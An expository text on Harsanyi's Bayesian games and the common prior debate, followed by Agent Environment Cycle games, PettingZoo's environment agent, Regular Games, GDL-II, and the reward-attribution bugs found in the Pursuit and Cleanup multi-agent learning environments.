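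Harsanyi calls this model and a game with a Nature player "Bayes-equivalent" if they have the same moves, types and payoffs, and if every type's belief equals the probability $p(t_{-i}\mid t_i)$ calculated from Nature's draw. If every type also has a positive probability, the two have the same Nash equilibria. The reason is that a player's expected payoff before the draw is a weighted sum:

$$W_i=\sum_{t_i}p(t_i)\,Z_i(t_i)$$

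$Z_i(t_i)$ is the expected payoff of player *i* after learning the type $t_i$. If the other players' policies are fixed, the player's plan for one type affects only that type's term in the sum, so the player maximizes the sum by maximizing each term.

A type with probability zero is an exception. If *p* = 1, the tough incumbent's term has no weight, so the tree has a Nash equilibrium in which a tough incumbent would share the market, even though its payoff is 1 from sharing and 2 from fighting. The model without Nature has no such equilibrium, because the tough type must also make its best move there.

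Reinhard Selten suggested to Harsanyi a third model, with a separate player for every type. The entry game then has three players: the entrant, a weak incumbent and a tough incumbent. A lottery selects which incumbent takes part, and the other receives nothing. The weak incumbent's expected payoffs are all *p* times what they were, which does not change its best move. The model's drawback is that it includes a firm that does not exist, but it removes the stage in which players do not know their own type. Harsanyi admitted that this stage was an unrealistic feature of the game with a Nature player.

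### Payoffs before and after the draw

Let *p* be 0.7 again, and suppose the entrant enters. Before the draw, the incumbent's expected payoff is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3. After the draw, it is 1 for a weak incumbent and 2 for a tough one. The entrant's expected payoff is 0.4 at both stages, because the entrant learns nothing from the draw.

An incumbent chooses between sharing and fighting in the same way whether it decides before or after learning its type, but the timing can matter for a contract. Suppose someone offers the incumbent a deal that would leave it with 0 if it is weak and 5 if it is tough. Before the draw, the deal is worth 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which is more than the 1.3 the incumbent expects without it, so the incumbent would sign. A weak incumbent that already knows its type would refuse.

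Real firms usually know their own costs when they negotiate. Harsanyi therefore warned against relying on the normal form, which contains only the expected payoffs before Nature draws the types. He proposed a "semi-normal form" that keeps a separate expected payoff for each type.

### Players with different priors

In the simple entry game, a disagreement about *p* is harmless. Suppose the entrant's prior probability of "weak" is 0.7, and the incumbent's, before it learns its own type, is 0.4. The incumbent knows its type by the time it moves, so it does not use its prior, and the modeller can write 0.7 on Nature's branch and get the right equilibrium. The players disagree only about expected payoffs calculated before the draw. If the entrant enters, the incumbent's expected payoff is 1.3 under the entrant's prior and 1.6 under the incumbent's own.

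The problem is more serious when both sides have private information. In the consultant example, suppose the entrant thinks the reports are guesswork, so it gives probability 0.6 to a weak incumbent whatever the report. The incumbent thinks the consultant is right three times in four, and each knows the other's opinion. A weak incumbent therefore expects a hopeful report with probability 3/4, and a tough one with probability 1/4.

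No common prior can produce these beliefs. The entrant's beliefs imply that the report is independent of the incumbent's type. Under a common prior, both types of incumbent would therefore have to assign the same probability to a hopeful report, but one type assigns it 3/4 and the other 1/4.

An analyst can still find the equilibrium by going through the types. The entrant enters after either report, with an expected payoff of 0.2. A weak incumbent shares, and a tough one fights. Selten's model still works, but Nature's factor $p_c(z)$ now depends on whose probabilities the analyst uses. How often each result occurs and what the game is worth therefore also depend on that choice.

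The two firms would also bet against each other. Suppose the incumbent wins $1 from the entrant if the report is right and pays the entrant $2 if it is wrong. Both types of incumbent expect to gain 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = $0.25. An entrant with a hopeful report believes there is a 0.6 probability that the report is right, and expects to gain $0.20. An entrant with a gloomy report puts the probability at 0.4 and expects to gain $0.80. All four types want the bet, although one side can win only what the other loses.

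A common prior rules this out. If every type of both players expected to gain, each player's average gain over Nature's draw would be positive, but the two averages must add up to zero. Conversely, if no common prior exists and the number of types is finite, there is some bet that every type would accept. This equivalence can fail when there are infinitely many types. *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States* has an example in which the players cannot agree on a trade before they learn their types but do agree on one afterwards.

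Harsanyi returned to these cases in 1968, in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, and proved that if a common prior exists, it is essentially unique. He also recommended using a model with a common prior unless there is a special reason not to.

### Whether the draw is a real event

Suppose the entrant enters, meets a tough incumbent and loses 1. With a weak incumbent the payoff would have been 1, so an analyst could say that Nature's move lowered the entrant's payoff by 2. This is a reasonable description of bad luck if the entrant picked one town at random from a hundred, and 70 of them had weak incumbents. It is harder to defend if there has only ever been one incumbent, with the same costs for decades, because the "draw" then describes only what the entrant did not know.

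Harsanyi thought of the draw as a simplified picture of the social process that had produced the players. In this picture, each player comes from a population of possible players with different costs and information. The common prior contains the probabilities that an outside observer would use if they knew everything the players know in common but none of their private information.

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) recounts Harsanyi's argument that everyone should be given the same prior because people's probabilities should differ only when their information differs. Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their present probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. The entrant and the incumbent openly disagree about the consultant, so they cannot have the same prior.

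Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, applied the common prior to the players' own moves as well, and concluded that anyone who thinks people assign probabilities to everything they are unsure of, as Bayesians do, must accept a form of equilibrium. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, replied that this conclusion does not follow under either of two interpretations of the model.

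On the hierarchy interpretation, the model only describes what the players believe now, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. Gul argues that neither the stage before Nature's draw nor an assumption about priors at that stage then has any meaning. On the prior interpretation, the players actually had a prior at some earlier time. Gul calls this interpretation "distinctively non-Bayesian" and objects both to the common prior and to the idea that players assign probabilities to their own actions.

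*Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin, 2016) has an example that shows why it is odd to assign probabilities to one's own actions. Ann and Bob can each yield or stand firm. Their common prior assigns probability 1/3 each to both yielding, only Ann yielding and only Bob yielding. If Ann yields, she believes that Bob yields with probability 1/2, but if she stands firm, she is certain that he yields. Her belief about Bob changes with her own choice, although she has learned nothing new about him. Guarino and Tsakas (2021) think this clearly conflicts with the usual Bayesian view that beliefs change only when new information arrives.

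Dekel and Gul (1997), in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, accept the common prior when there was a real stage before the players got their private information. Suppose two oil companies each take a soil sample from the same tract, and published experiments give the odds of finding oil and of each possible sample. Before sampling, the companies had the same information and good reason to share a prior. An auction can be similar if the bidders come from a population whose tastes everyone knows.

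Their objection concerns players who simply have beliefs, with no such history. Suppose two traders both know that a mine has flooded, but neither knows whether the other knows. A model of this situation, adapted from Dekel and Gul, needs four states:

| State | Mine | Trader 1 knows of a flood | Trader 2 knows of a flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | flooded | yes | yes |
| **b** | flooded | yes | no |
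| **c** | flooded | no | yes |
| **d** | dry | no | no |

The true state is **a**. Trader 1 cannot tell it from **b**, and Trader 2 cannot tell it from **c**. The model includes state **d** only because Trader 1 thinks that Trader 2 may be uninformed, and an uninformed trader would think that the mine might be dry. Both traders know that **d** is false, but a common prior must still give it a probability, and Dekel and Gul see no basis for that probability. The model started from the beliefs people hold once they have their information, and those beliefs do not include a prior.

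Dekel and Gul also use this example against the argument that people with the same information would have the same beliefs. Testing this argument would require giving Trader 1 the same information as Trader 2. But Trader 2's information includes uncertainty about whether Trader 1 knows about the flood, and Trader 1 cannot be uncertain about that.

Aumann replied to Gul's comment in *Common Priors* (1998). He maintained that the common prior expresses the idea that differences in probabilities come from differences in information. In Hanson's (2006) summary of the argument, rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs, so common knowledge of rationality implies a common prior. As a principle about rational belief, this does not require a historical draw, but it does require that the players could in principle have had the same information, which Dekel and Gul deny.

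Aumann had once tried to describe a stage at which everyone really would be the same. Gilboa (1992), in *Why the Empty Shells Were Not Fired*, explains why the attempt does not appear in the 1987 paper. People differ in their experiences and genes, so Aumann imagined "empty shells", reasoners who have not yet learned which person they will become. The shells would have the same prior because nothing would distinguish them. Aumann then realized that two shells could contain exactly the same sentences, including "I am more likely to become player 1 than the other shell is", and still disagree, because "I" refers to a different shell in each. Gilboa adds that a shell with no idea of its own identity could never learn it. For example, hearing that the shell by the window is David would not help a shell that did not know whether it was by the window.

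In *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, Bonanno and Nehring (1996) avoid the earlier stage by restating the assumption as a condition on players' current beliefs. The bets above suggest how this is possible, since we can find out whether every type would accept some bet without knowing what anyone believed in the past. This answers the objection that the assumption is meaningless, but not the objection that it may be false.

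Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, sees no obvious reason for economists to let people differ in their tastes but not in their priors. Economists rely for both on Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, which derives a person's utilities and probabilities from that person's own choices.

One common answer is that models could not predict much without this assumption. Hellman, a game theorist at the Hebrew University, reports the worry that "anything is possible" once priors may differ. That is an exaggeration, as shown by a result Dekel and Gul describe for games in which the players first see private signals and may have different priors about them. Equilibrium in these games still rules out any policy that is worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. It also rules out any policy that becomes worse in this way once the earlier ones are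 removed, and so on. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* follows Morris in looking for further limits.

Another answer is that people who see enough of the same evidence will end up agreeing, whatever their priors, but this depends on how sure they are of what the evidence means. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) models two people who start from different priors and see the same endless series of signals. They come to agree under mild conditions if both are certain how to interpret the signals, but may never agree if they are unsure. For example, an entrant and an incumbent with different views of the consultant's reliability could keep reading the same reports forever and still disagree about the next one.

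## Agent Environment Cycle games: the environment as an agent

In Harsanyi's games, Nature moves once, before the players do. In multi-agent learning environments, random events can happen at any time, and a POSG includes them in its transition function. *Agent Environment Cycle Games* (Terry, Grammel et al., 2020) proposed a model in which agents act one at a time and the environment takes its own turns, much as Nature does in a game tree.

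Agent Environment Cycle games have agents act one at a time, mainly because programs work this way. In a partially observable stochastic game (POSG), the agents act at once, but a computer normally updates them one after another. The order can change the result, and programmers easily overlook this because a POSG has no order within a step. POSGs are also awkward for chess, since the waiting player has to submit a dummy action. Game trees handle turns well, but their formal definition has payoffs only at the end of play, while learning programs often need rewards along the way.

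Terry, Black and colleagues (2020) presented PettingZoo, a Python library of multi-agent environments based on the new model. They call the environment agent "analogous to the Nature agent from EFGs" (extensive-form games) and write that it allows "more comprehensive attribution of rewards, causes of agent death". Whether it does depends on where the modeller puts the rewards.

### The definition

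An Agent Environment Cycle game, or AEC game, has agents 1 to *N* and an environment agent, which is agent 0. Its states, actions and possible observations are the same kinds of sets as in a POSG. The other parts are:

- $T_i(s, a_i)$, the state that follows when agent *i* takes action $a_i$ in state *s*. There is no randomness in this step.
- $P(s, s')$, the probability that a turn by the environment agent changes state *s* to $s'$. The environment agent has only one action, the "null action", so it has nothing to choose.
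- $R_i(s, j, a, s', r)$, the probability that agent *i* receives the reward *r* when agent *j* takes action *a* in state *s* and the game moves to $s'$.
- $O_i(s, \omega)$, the probability that agent *i* observes $\omega$ in state *s*.
- $\nu(s, i, a, j)$, the probability that agent *j* acts next after agent *i* has taken action *a* in state *s*. This is the next-agent function.

On each turn, the agent due to move receives an observation and chooses an action. The state changes, and every agent receives a partial reward, which may be zero. The next-agent function then selects who moves next. An agent's full reward for an action is the sum of its partial rewards from that action until its next turn, so the total is unknown until the others have moved.

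The next-agent function can represent games like Uno, in which a card may reverse the order of play or skip a player. In chess, the environment agent takes a turn after each player's move. If the environment agent instead acts only after all the other agents have moved, those agents are in effect acting simultaneously.

In the farmer's game, planting early always leads to a state with an early crop in the ground. The environment agent moves next and brings frost with probability 0.3. Planting and frost are again separate steps, as in the tree, and the farmer receives the reward of 20 or 100 on the environment's step.

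The environment agent still differs from Nature. Nature's branches are separate moves even when they have the same effect, while $P$ contains only the probability of each next state. If frost and hail both ruin the crop, the modeller therefore has to include the cause in the state to tell them apart, as with a POSG's transition function.

The environment agent also doesn't make every random draw. Suppose an agent digs for treasure and finds 5 coins half the time. The modeller can write this into the reward function, which may be random, so that the coins arrive on the digger's own step. Last-mover attribution credits a reward to the player whose step immediately produced it, so it would credit the digger with luck. The next-agent function and the observations can be random too. In a game tree, Nature would make all these draws. An AEC modeller who wants to keep luck separate has to move these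 draws to the environment's turns.

### Two agents reach for the same tile

In the PettingZoo paper, Terry and colleagues give an example in which two agents, Alice and Bob, try to step onto the same tile. Suppose the tile is between them and holds an apple worth 10, and each agent can reach for it or wait. If only one reaches, that agent gets the apple. If both reach, a fair coin decides who gets the tile, and the other bumps into the winner and loses 2.

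In the AEC version, Alice and Bob first commit to their actions, and the environment agent then carries them out. This is one possible cycle:

| Step | Who acts | Action | State afterwards | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | reach | tile free, Alice's reach queued | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Bob | reach | tile free, both reaches queued | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Environment | null | Bob on the tile (probability 1/2) | −2 | 10 |

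When Bob chooses, he observes only that the tile is free, not what Alice has queued. At the end of the cycle it is Alice's turn again, and her total reward for reaching is 0 + 0 − 2 = −2. Bob's total also includes whatever he receives on Alice's next step, because his next turn comes after hers.

The game changes if Alice's action takes effect immediately. She gets the apple on her own step, and Bob sees that the tile is occupied and waits. A badly written program can produce yet another result. It shows both agents the free tile, and then carries out Alice's action before Bob's. Bob reaches for a tile that is no longer free. The expected rewards in the three versions are:

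| Version | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Both reaches queued, coin decides | 4 | 4 |
| Alice moves before Bob looks | 10 | 0 |
| Alice moves after Bob looks, before he acts | 10 | −2 |

Programmers call the fault in the last version a race condition, because the result depends on an internal order hidden from the agents. Terry and colleagues found one in Cleanup, a popular environment for multi-agent learning. Modelling the tile game as an AEC game doesn't by itself make it fair, but the modeller has to state the order of play.

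### Turning a POSG into an AEC game

The queue works for any POSG. Each state of the new AEC game consists of a POSG state *s* and one slot for each agent's action. When agent *i* takes action *b*, it only changes its own slot:

$$T_i\big((s,a_1,\dots,a_i,\dots,a_N),\,b\big)=(s,a_1,\dots,b,\dots,a_N)$$

After agent *N*, the environment agent resolves the whole queue $a=(a_1,\dots,a_N)$ with the probabilities of the POSG's transition function *T*:

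$$P\big((s,a),(s',a)\big)=T(s'\mid s,a)$$

On this step, each agent *i* receives the entire POSG reward $R_i(s,a,s')$. All partial rewards on the agents' own steps are zero. The next-agent function runs through agents 1 to *N*, then agent 0, then returns to agent 1, so one step of the POSG becomes a cycle of *N* + 1 steps.

The proof that the two games are equivalent is by induction on the number of cycles. Suppose that after *t* cycles, every history of states, actions, observations and rewards has the same probability as after *t* steps of the POSG. Let *s* be the current state, and let $h_i$ be what agent *i* has seen and done so far.

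1. In the POSG, the agents choose the joint action *a* with probability $\prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, where $\pi_i$ is the policy of agent *i*.
2. In the AEC game, agent 1 chooses first, but its action changes only the queue. Agent 2 cannot see the queue, so its choice still depends only on $h_2$. The same is true of the later agents, and the joint action again has probability $\prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$.
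3. The next state is $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ in both games, and the rewards are $R_i(s,a,s')$ in both.

Multiplying these factors gives each longer history the same probability in both games. The agents receive their new observations slightly later in the AEC game, at the start of their next turns, but the POSG part of the state is still $s'$ at that point.

Terry and colleagues compare this to a card game in which each player chooses a card and all the players reveal their choices together. The result would be the same if they took turns placing a card face down and then turned all the cards over. Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2022) note in *The Ludii Game Description Language is Universal* that game theorists use the same method to represent simultaneous moves in a tree.

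### Observations that depend on actions

The published proof has a gap in its treatment of observations. In the POSG that Terry and colleagues define, an agent's observation can depend on its own latest action as well as on the new state. But their AEC version sets agent *i*'s observation to $O_i(s)$, which leaves out the action.

Suppose Alice has a third option, which is to listen for worms in the apple. If she listens, she finds out with 90% reliability whether the apple is good, and otherwise she learns nothing. An observation function that depends only on *s* cannot represent the difference between listening and waiting. Fortunately, Alice's last action is still in her slot when her next turn begins, so the modeller can repair the proof by using it:

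$$O'_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)=O_i(a_i,s)$$

Some definitions of a POSG, such as the one in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), are more general: an agent's observation may depend on everyone's actions. The same repair fails under these definitions. Suppose Bob should hear whether Alice reached for the apple in the previous cycle. By his turn, Alice has already replaced that action with a new one, so Bob would instead learn what she is about to do.

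*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses a definition in which the game draws all the agents' observations together, so fog can blur Alice's and Bob's views at the same time. An AEC game draws each observation separately, but it can handle all such cases if the environment agent draws the observations while resolving the queue and stores them in the state. Each agent then reads its own observation on its next turn.

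Two smaller mismatches occur at the start of the game. First, an agent in an AEC game receives an observation before its first action, but in Terry and colleagues' POSG the first observation comes after the first action. This makes no difference if everyone knows the starting state. Second, the PettingZoo paper defines AEC games so that the environment agent moves first, but Terry and colleagues' conversion begins with agent 1. If the environment agent moved first, it would resolve the arbitrary actions the modeller used to fill the empty slots. Adding a starting state that the environment agent leaves without resolving anything avoids this.

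### Turning an AEC game into a POSG

To convert in the other direction, Terry and colleagues store the current mover in the state. A POSG state is now a pair (*s*, *j*), where *j* is the agent whose turn it is. All the agents submit an action at every step, but only $a_j$ has any effect:

$$T\big((s',j')\mid(s,j),a\big)=\nu(s,j,a_j,j')\,\Pr(s'\mid s,j,a_j)$$

If *j* is an ordinary agent, the last factor is 1 when $s' = T_j(s,a_j)$ and 0 otherwise. If *j* is the environment agent, the last factor is $P(s,s')$. Each turn of the AEC game becomes one step of the POSG, so a cycle of the tile game takes three steps.

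The POSG has a fixed reward for every transition, while an AEC game may draw the reward at random. For games with random rewards, Terry and colleagues also store the latest rewards in the POSG's state. The transition function samples these rewards, and the reward function returns the stored values.

This conversion can give the agents extra information because it leaves the observation functions unchanged. Every agent in a POSG receives an observation after every step, whereas an agent in an AEC game receives one only on its turn.

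Suppose Bob puts a coin in one of his open hands, the environment agent closes both hands, and Alice guesses where the coin is. She wins 1 if she is right and loses 1 if she is wrong. In the AEC game, her turn comes after the hands are closed, so if Bob chooses a hand at random, her expected payoff is 0. In the converted game, she also receives an observation right after Bob's move. If her observation function for that state shows the open hands, she can win every time.

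Extra observations can help even when nothing changes between them. Suppose Alice has a noisy sensor for whether the apple is good, and each reading is correct with probability 0.8. She gets one reading per cycle in the AEC game but three independent readings in the converted tile game. If she goes with the majority of the three, she is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

A modeller can fix this by giving agent *i* its usual observation when *j* = *i* and a blank one otherwise, but the agent can still count the blanks. Kovařík and colleagues exclude a game in which a coin decides who moves first and neither player knows the order. An AEC game can represent this game because an agent learns nothing until its own turn. In the POSG, an agent that moves second has received one more blank, so it knows that it is second and can act differently than it would if it moved first.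 The equivalence is exact only if policies must ignore blank observations.

The PettingZoo software has a converter for turn-based games that collects observations for all the agents after every move, so it could reveal a passing secret like Bob's open hand. Another converter combines a whole cycle into one step. According to PettingZoo, this assumes that the agents move in a fixed cycle and that their observations do not change until the cycle ends. PettingZoo converts an environment only if its author has marked it as suitable.

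### Discounting once per cycle

Most learning programs discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives *k* steps from now by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* includes $\gamma$ in the definition of a POSG. Terry and colleagues leave it out, and their proofs compare only undiscounted rewards.

With discounting, the longer cycle can change the best policy. Suppose there are two agents, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and Alice can have 10 at the end of this cycle or 12 at the end of the next. In the POSG, the 12 comes one step later than the 10, so it is worth 12 × 0.9 = 10.8 and she should wait. In the AEC game, the 12 comes three steps later. If the program discounts at every step, it is worth only 12 × 0.9³ ≈ 8.7, and she should take the 10.

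The program should therefore discount once per cycle, or use a factor of $0.9^{1/3}$, about 0.965, at each step. When an AEC game is converted to a POSG, a round takes several POSG steps, so a modeller who wants to discount once per round cannot apply the full factor at every step. If the number of turns in a round varies, as in Uno, no constant factor per step gives one discount per round. The factor can instead depend on the stored mover, so that discounting applies only on the environment's steps.

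### All rewards arrive on the environment's step

With these repairs, a POSG and its AEC version produce the same states, observations and total rewards with the same probabilities. But in the converted game, all rewards occur on the environment agent's step, so last-mover attribution credits them all to the environment, however much the other agents contributed.

Take the cycle in which Alice loses 2. The last mover was the environment agent. Counterfactual attribution, which compares an outcome with what would have happened under a different move, gives a more useful answer:

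| Change | Alice's reward | Difference from −2 |
|---|---|---|
| The coin favours Alice | 10 | 12 |
| Bob waits | 10 | 12 |
| Alice waits | 0 | 2 |

Anyone can calculate these figures from the original POSG, since its transition and reward functions cover all the alternatives. The conversion gives the environment a turn but adds no information about who produced what.

New information comes only from a modeller who knows where each part of a reward arises. Suppose reaching also costs Alice 1 in energy, so her reward in this cycle is −3. One AEC game charges the 1 on her own step and the 2 on the environment's step. Another charges all 3 on the environment's step. The totals per cycle are the same, so both are equivalent to the same POSG by the standard of the proof, but last-mover attribution divides the loss differently. Nothing in the number −3 shows how to split it. (By splitting rewards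 into steps, Terry and colleagues found a source of needless noise in Pursuit, an environment in which agents chase moving targets.)

A POSG can also keep this information without an environment agent. If the modeller starts with the AEC game that charges Alice for energy on her own step, and stores the mover in the state, the charge of 1 arrives at a POSG step whose state records Alice as the mover. Converting that POSG back to an AEC game with the queue turns each of its three steps into three, for nine steps per cycle. Every reward now arrives on a new environment step. The state still contains Alice's name, but an analyst who reads only the label of the last mover would miss it.

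The information does disappear when a program combines the whole cycle into one step and adds up the rewards. PettingZoo notes that this may also move rewards to a different time. For example, if Alice's step in the second cycle gives Bob a reward of -4, the AEC form counts it towards Bob's action in the first cycle because he has not moved again yet, while the combined form counts it in the second cycle.

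### PettingZoo's optional environment agent

PettingZoo is based on the AEC model, but it doesn't require an environment agent. In the library's paper, Terry and colleagues explain that people rarely use one and that it makes the interface more cumbersome. A programmer who wants one adds an agent called `env`, which takes `None` as its action. Without it, the environment's turn merges with the previous agent's turn.

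The merged step can be random, although the formal model makes every ordinary agent's step deterministic. Merging the steps also changes which agent moves last. PettingZoo's function for converting simultaneous environments into AEC form stores each action until the last agent has chosen, then resolves them all within that agent's step. In the tile game, Alice's −2 and Bob's 10 would both arrive on Bob's step. If the programmer listed Bob first, they would arrive on Alice's step, even though the game's rules were the same.

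The environment agent is still optional in PettingZoo as of version 1.26.1 (April 2026), the latest in its *Release Notes*. *Basic Usage* recommends it for "certain cases" in which it helps to separate the agents' actions from the environment's, and still suggests the name `env` and the action `None`. The name distinguishes the environment agent from a dead agent, which also has to take `None` on its final turn.

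With such an agent in place, a short program can print the rewards from each step:

```python
game.reset()

for name in game.agent_iter():
    observation, reward, termination, truncation, info = game.last()
    if name == "env" or termination or truncation:
        action = None
    else:
        action = policy(name, observation)
    game.step(action)
    print(name, game.rewards)      # rewards from this step only
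```

The function `last()` returns an agent's total reward since its previous turn, which is what a learning program normally needs. Last-mover attribution instead uses the attribute `rewards`, which contains only the partial rewards from the latest step. If `env` is missing, the program still runs but attributes the environment's effects to another agent.

PettingZoo's *AEC API*, the current reference page for the model, presents the merged turn as an advantage. In OpenSpiel, the user's program must draw and apply each chance move, as in the Kuhn poker program, which can cause mistakes and problems with random seeds. PettingZoo updates the environment internally after each agent's step. This is simpler for users who only want to train agents, but it gives up the separate turn that the 2020 paper recommended for attribution. In December 2022, the project removed the diagrams of the AEC cycle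 from the pages for individual environments.

### Keeper and random

To resolve the tile game, the environment agent first checks whether both agents reached for the tile, which involves no chance, and then tosses a coin. An AEC modeller can split these tasks into two consecutive turns, but both turns belong to agent 0.

Miernik, Szykuła and colleagues (2026), in *Regular Games*, assign these tasks to two different players. Regular Games is a language for general game playing, a field in which researchers write programs that can play any game from a description of its rules. Besides the ordinary players, each game has two system players:

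- The keeper does the bookkeeping. It updates the state and can reveal information to particular players. It must have exactly one legal move whenever its turn comes.
- Random draws one of its legal moves, all with equal probability.

Neither the keeper nor random receives a score. In the tile game, the keeper would compare the two hidden actions and pass the turn to random only if they conflicted. Random would have two moves, one for each possible winner. A record of the play would then show whether chance was involved, without anyone having to look up the probabilities.

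Although random always draws uniformly, a designer can produce unequal probabilities by duplicating moves. For the farmer's frost, random could have ten moves, three of which bring frost. This works for every probability that is a fraction of whole numbers. Miernik and colleagues prove that Regular Games can describe every finite turn-based game with such probabilities, including games with hidden information. In the proof, they go through the game tree node by node and give Nature's moves to random. After each move, the keeper tells the players which information sets they are in.

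In this construction, the keeper also records the scores at the end of play, so crediting each payoff to the last player to move would credit them all to the keeper, which never has a choice. The separate random player shows where chance entered the game, but an analyst still has to compare alternatives to find out how much it mattered.

Ludii, a system for describing traditional games, has no player for chance. When a random event is due, an ordinary player receives a single legal move, which the system has already drawn at random. The choice of player affects last-mover attribution, although Soemers and colleagues say it does not matter because that player has no choice of move. For example, if the designer has Bob make the forced move after a collision and Alice loses the coin flip, the record lists Bob as the mover.

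### The random role in GDL-II

GDL-II, the extension of the Game Description Language that Thielscher introduced in 2010, already had a random player like the one in Regular Games. GDL-II adds just two keywords to the original language, `sees` and `random`. The keyword `sees` controls what each player learns. Thielscher describes `random` as a player that "always makes a purely random choice among its legal moves" and adds that game theorists often call this player "nature".

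In GDL-II, all the players, including the random player, move together at each step, so there may be no single last mover. A fixed rule determines the next state from their moves. In a turn-based game, every player except the one whose turn it is has just one legal move, such as doing nothing.

He and Thielscher (2026), in *An ASP-based approach to Solving General Stochastic Two-Player Games*, give a small example. Player x chooses left or right while random chooses *a*, *b* or *c*, each with probability 1/3. The results for x are:

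| | Random plays *a* | Random plays *b* | Random plays *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x plays left** | win | win | lose |
| **x plays right** | lose | lose | win |

Player x wins with probability 2/3 by playing left and 1/3 by playing right. To solve larger games, He and Thielscher calculate the best winning chance x can guarantee. At each step, they average over random's legal moves, assume the opponent picks the worst move for x, and choose the best move for x.

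Suppose x plays left, random plays *c*, and x loses. If x had played right and random had still played *c*, x would have won. The same draw determines the result of either move, as a frost drawn at the root does in the farmer's game. An AEC game in which the environment agent moves after x could have the same winning probabilities without a shared draw linking the two results.

The answer still depends on how the designer wrote the rules. If playing right won on *a* instead of *c*, each choice would have the same probability of winning as before, but x would have lost on *c* either way.

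## Whose move produced the reward: the Pursuit and Cleanup environments

Terry and colleagues developed the AEC model after finding faults in two popular learning environments, Pursuit and Cleanup. Both faults came from treating the agents as acting at the same time. In Pursuit, a random event occurred between the agents' moves and their reward. In Cleanup, the effect of an action depended on the agent's place in a list.

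### Pursuit: checking for captures after the evaders move

In Pursuit, which Gupta and colleagues released in 2017, eight pursuers controlled by a learning program chase 30 evaders that move at random. Each pursuer sees the 7 by 7 block of tiles around itself and can move one tile or stay put. When pursuers surround an evader on all sides, or on all sides not blocked by the board's edges, each pursuer involved receives a reward of 5. Touching an evader earns 0.01. According to PettingZoo's *Pursuit*, the reference page for the current version, the board has 16 by 16 tiles, and play stops after 500 cycles if any evaders remain.

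In the original program, the pursuers moved first, then the evaders moved, and then the program checked for captures. Because evaders and pursuers can share a tile, an evader with a pursuer on every side could escape before the check.

Suppose four pursuers surround an evader in the open, and the evader is equally likely to stay or to move in any of the four directions. The capture succeeds only if it stays, so each pursuer receives 5 with probability 1/5 and nothing otherwise. The expected reward is 1, with a standard deviation of 2. A POSG reports only the final 5 or 0. Step-by-step accounting splits it in two:

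| Step | Reward to each of the four pursuers |
|---|---|
| Pursuers close off the evader | 5 |
| Evaders move | −5 with probability 4/5, otherwise 0 |

Terry and colleagues noticed the random second part of the reward when they had to assign rewards to individual steps. They removed it by swapping two lines of code, so that the program checks for captures before the evaders move. They call this "reward pruning", which means leaving out a part of the reward that the agents cannot learn to influence.

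### Four runs with each version

To test the change, Terry and colleagues trained pursuers with and without pruning, four times each. With Ape-X DQN, the best learning algorithm for Pursuit at the time, pruning gave better results every time and 22.03% more total reward on average. With PPO, another common algorithm, the average gain was 16.12%.

Four runs are enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. If pruning made no difference, the pruned run would win all four paired comparisons with probability 1/16. If "every time" means that even the worst pruned run beat the best unpruned one, the probability is 1/70. The similar result with PPO adds some support. But four runs are too few to estimate the gain to two decimal places, because a single run that scores 40 points above the rest raises the average by 10.

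The gain is harder to interpret. In the example, the random part averages −4, so removing it raises the expected reward from 1 to 5 even if the pursuers learn nothing new. Replacing the random part with its average would remove only the noise and leave the expected reward at 1.

The change can also alter which policy is best. Suppose that an evader stays where it is when it tries to move off the board. In a corner, it then stays with probability 3/5, and two pursuers are enough to close it off. The total expected reward from one attempt is:

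| | Four pursuers in the open | Two pursuers in a corner |
|---|---|---|
| **Check after the evaders move** | 4 × 1 = 4 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| **Check before the evaders move** | 4 × 5 = 20 | 2 × 5 = 10 |

Pursuers do better by driving evaders into corners under the original order, and by surrounding them in the open under the new one. The evaders move randomly, but the pursuers can influence how much reward they lose to those moves, so this part of the reward is learnable. In the farmer's game, a program that pruned the environment's step would have nothing to learn from.

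A fair test of pruning as a training method would score both sets of trained pursuers under the original order. Terry and colleagues report total rewards without saying which order they used for scoring. Their result shows that pursuers collect more reward in the changed environment, but not that they became better at the original task. The current PettingZoo version includes the pruning, so its scores cannot be compared with those from the 2017 program.

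### Cleanup: two beams and two dirty tiles

Cleanup comes from a 2018 paper by Hughes and colleagues. Agents earn rewards by collecting apples, but apples grow only if an agent cleans the river, which earns no reward. Terry and colleagues found the bug in an open-source version that Vinitsky and colleagues published in 2019.

An agent cleans by firing a beam that travels up to five tiles forward. The beam passes over clean water, stops at the first dirty tile and cleans it. Two more beams run alongside it, starting from the tiles to the agent's left and right. This layout is enough to produce the bug:

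```
.  .  A  .  .        A = Alice, facing down
.  .  .  .  .        B = Bob, facing right
B  .  N  .  F        N = near dirty tile, F = far dirty tile
```

Alice's beams can reach N but not F. Bob's main beam is long enough for both, but N is in the way. Both agents see two dirty tiles, and both choose to clean. The program then fires their beams in the order in which it lists the agents:

| | Alice is first in the list | Bob is first in the list |
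|---|---|---|
| **First beam** | Alice's beam cleans N and stops | Bob's beam cleans N and stops |
| **Second beam** | Bob's beam passes over N and cleans F | Alice's beam passes over N and finds nothing to clean |
| **Dirty tiles left** | none | F |
| **Tiles cleaned** | Alice 1, Bob 1 | Alice 0, Bob 1 |

The agents' positions, observations and actions are the same in both columns. The programmers had thought about conflicts, since the program chooses at random when two agents try to enter the same tile, but they missed this one, and it went unnoticed for years.

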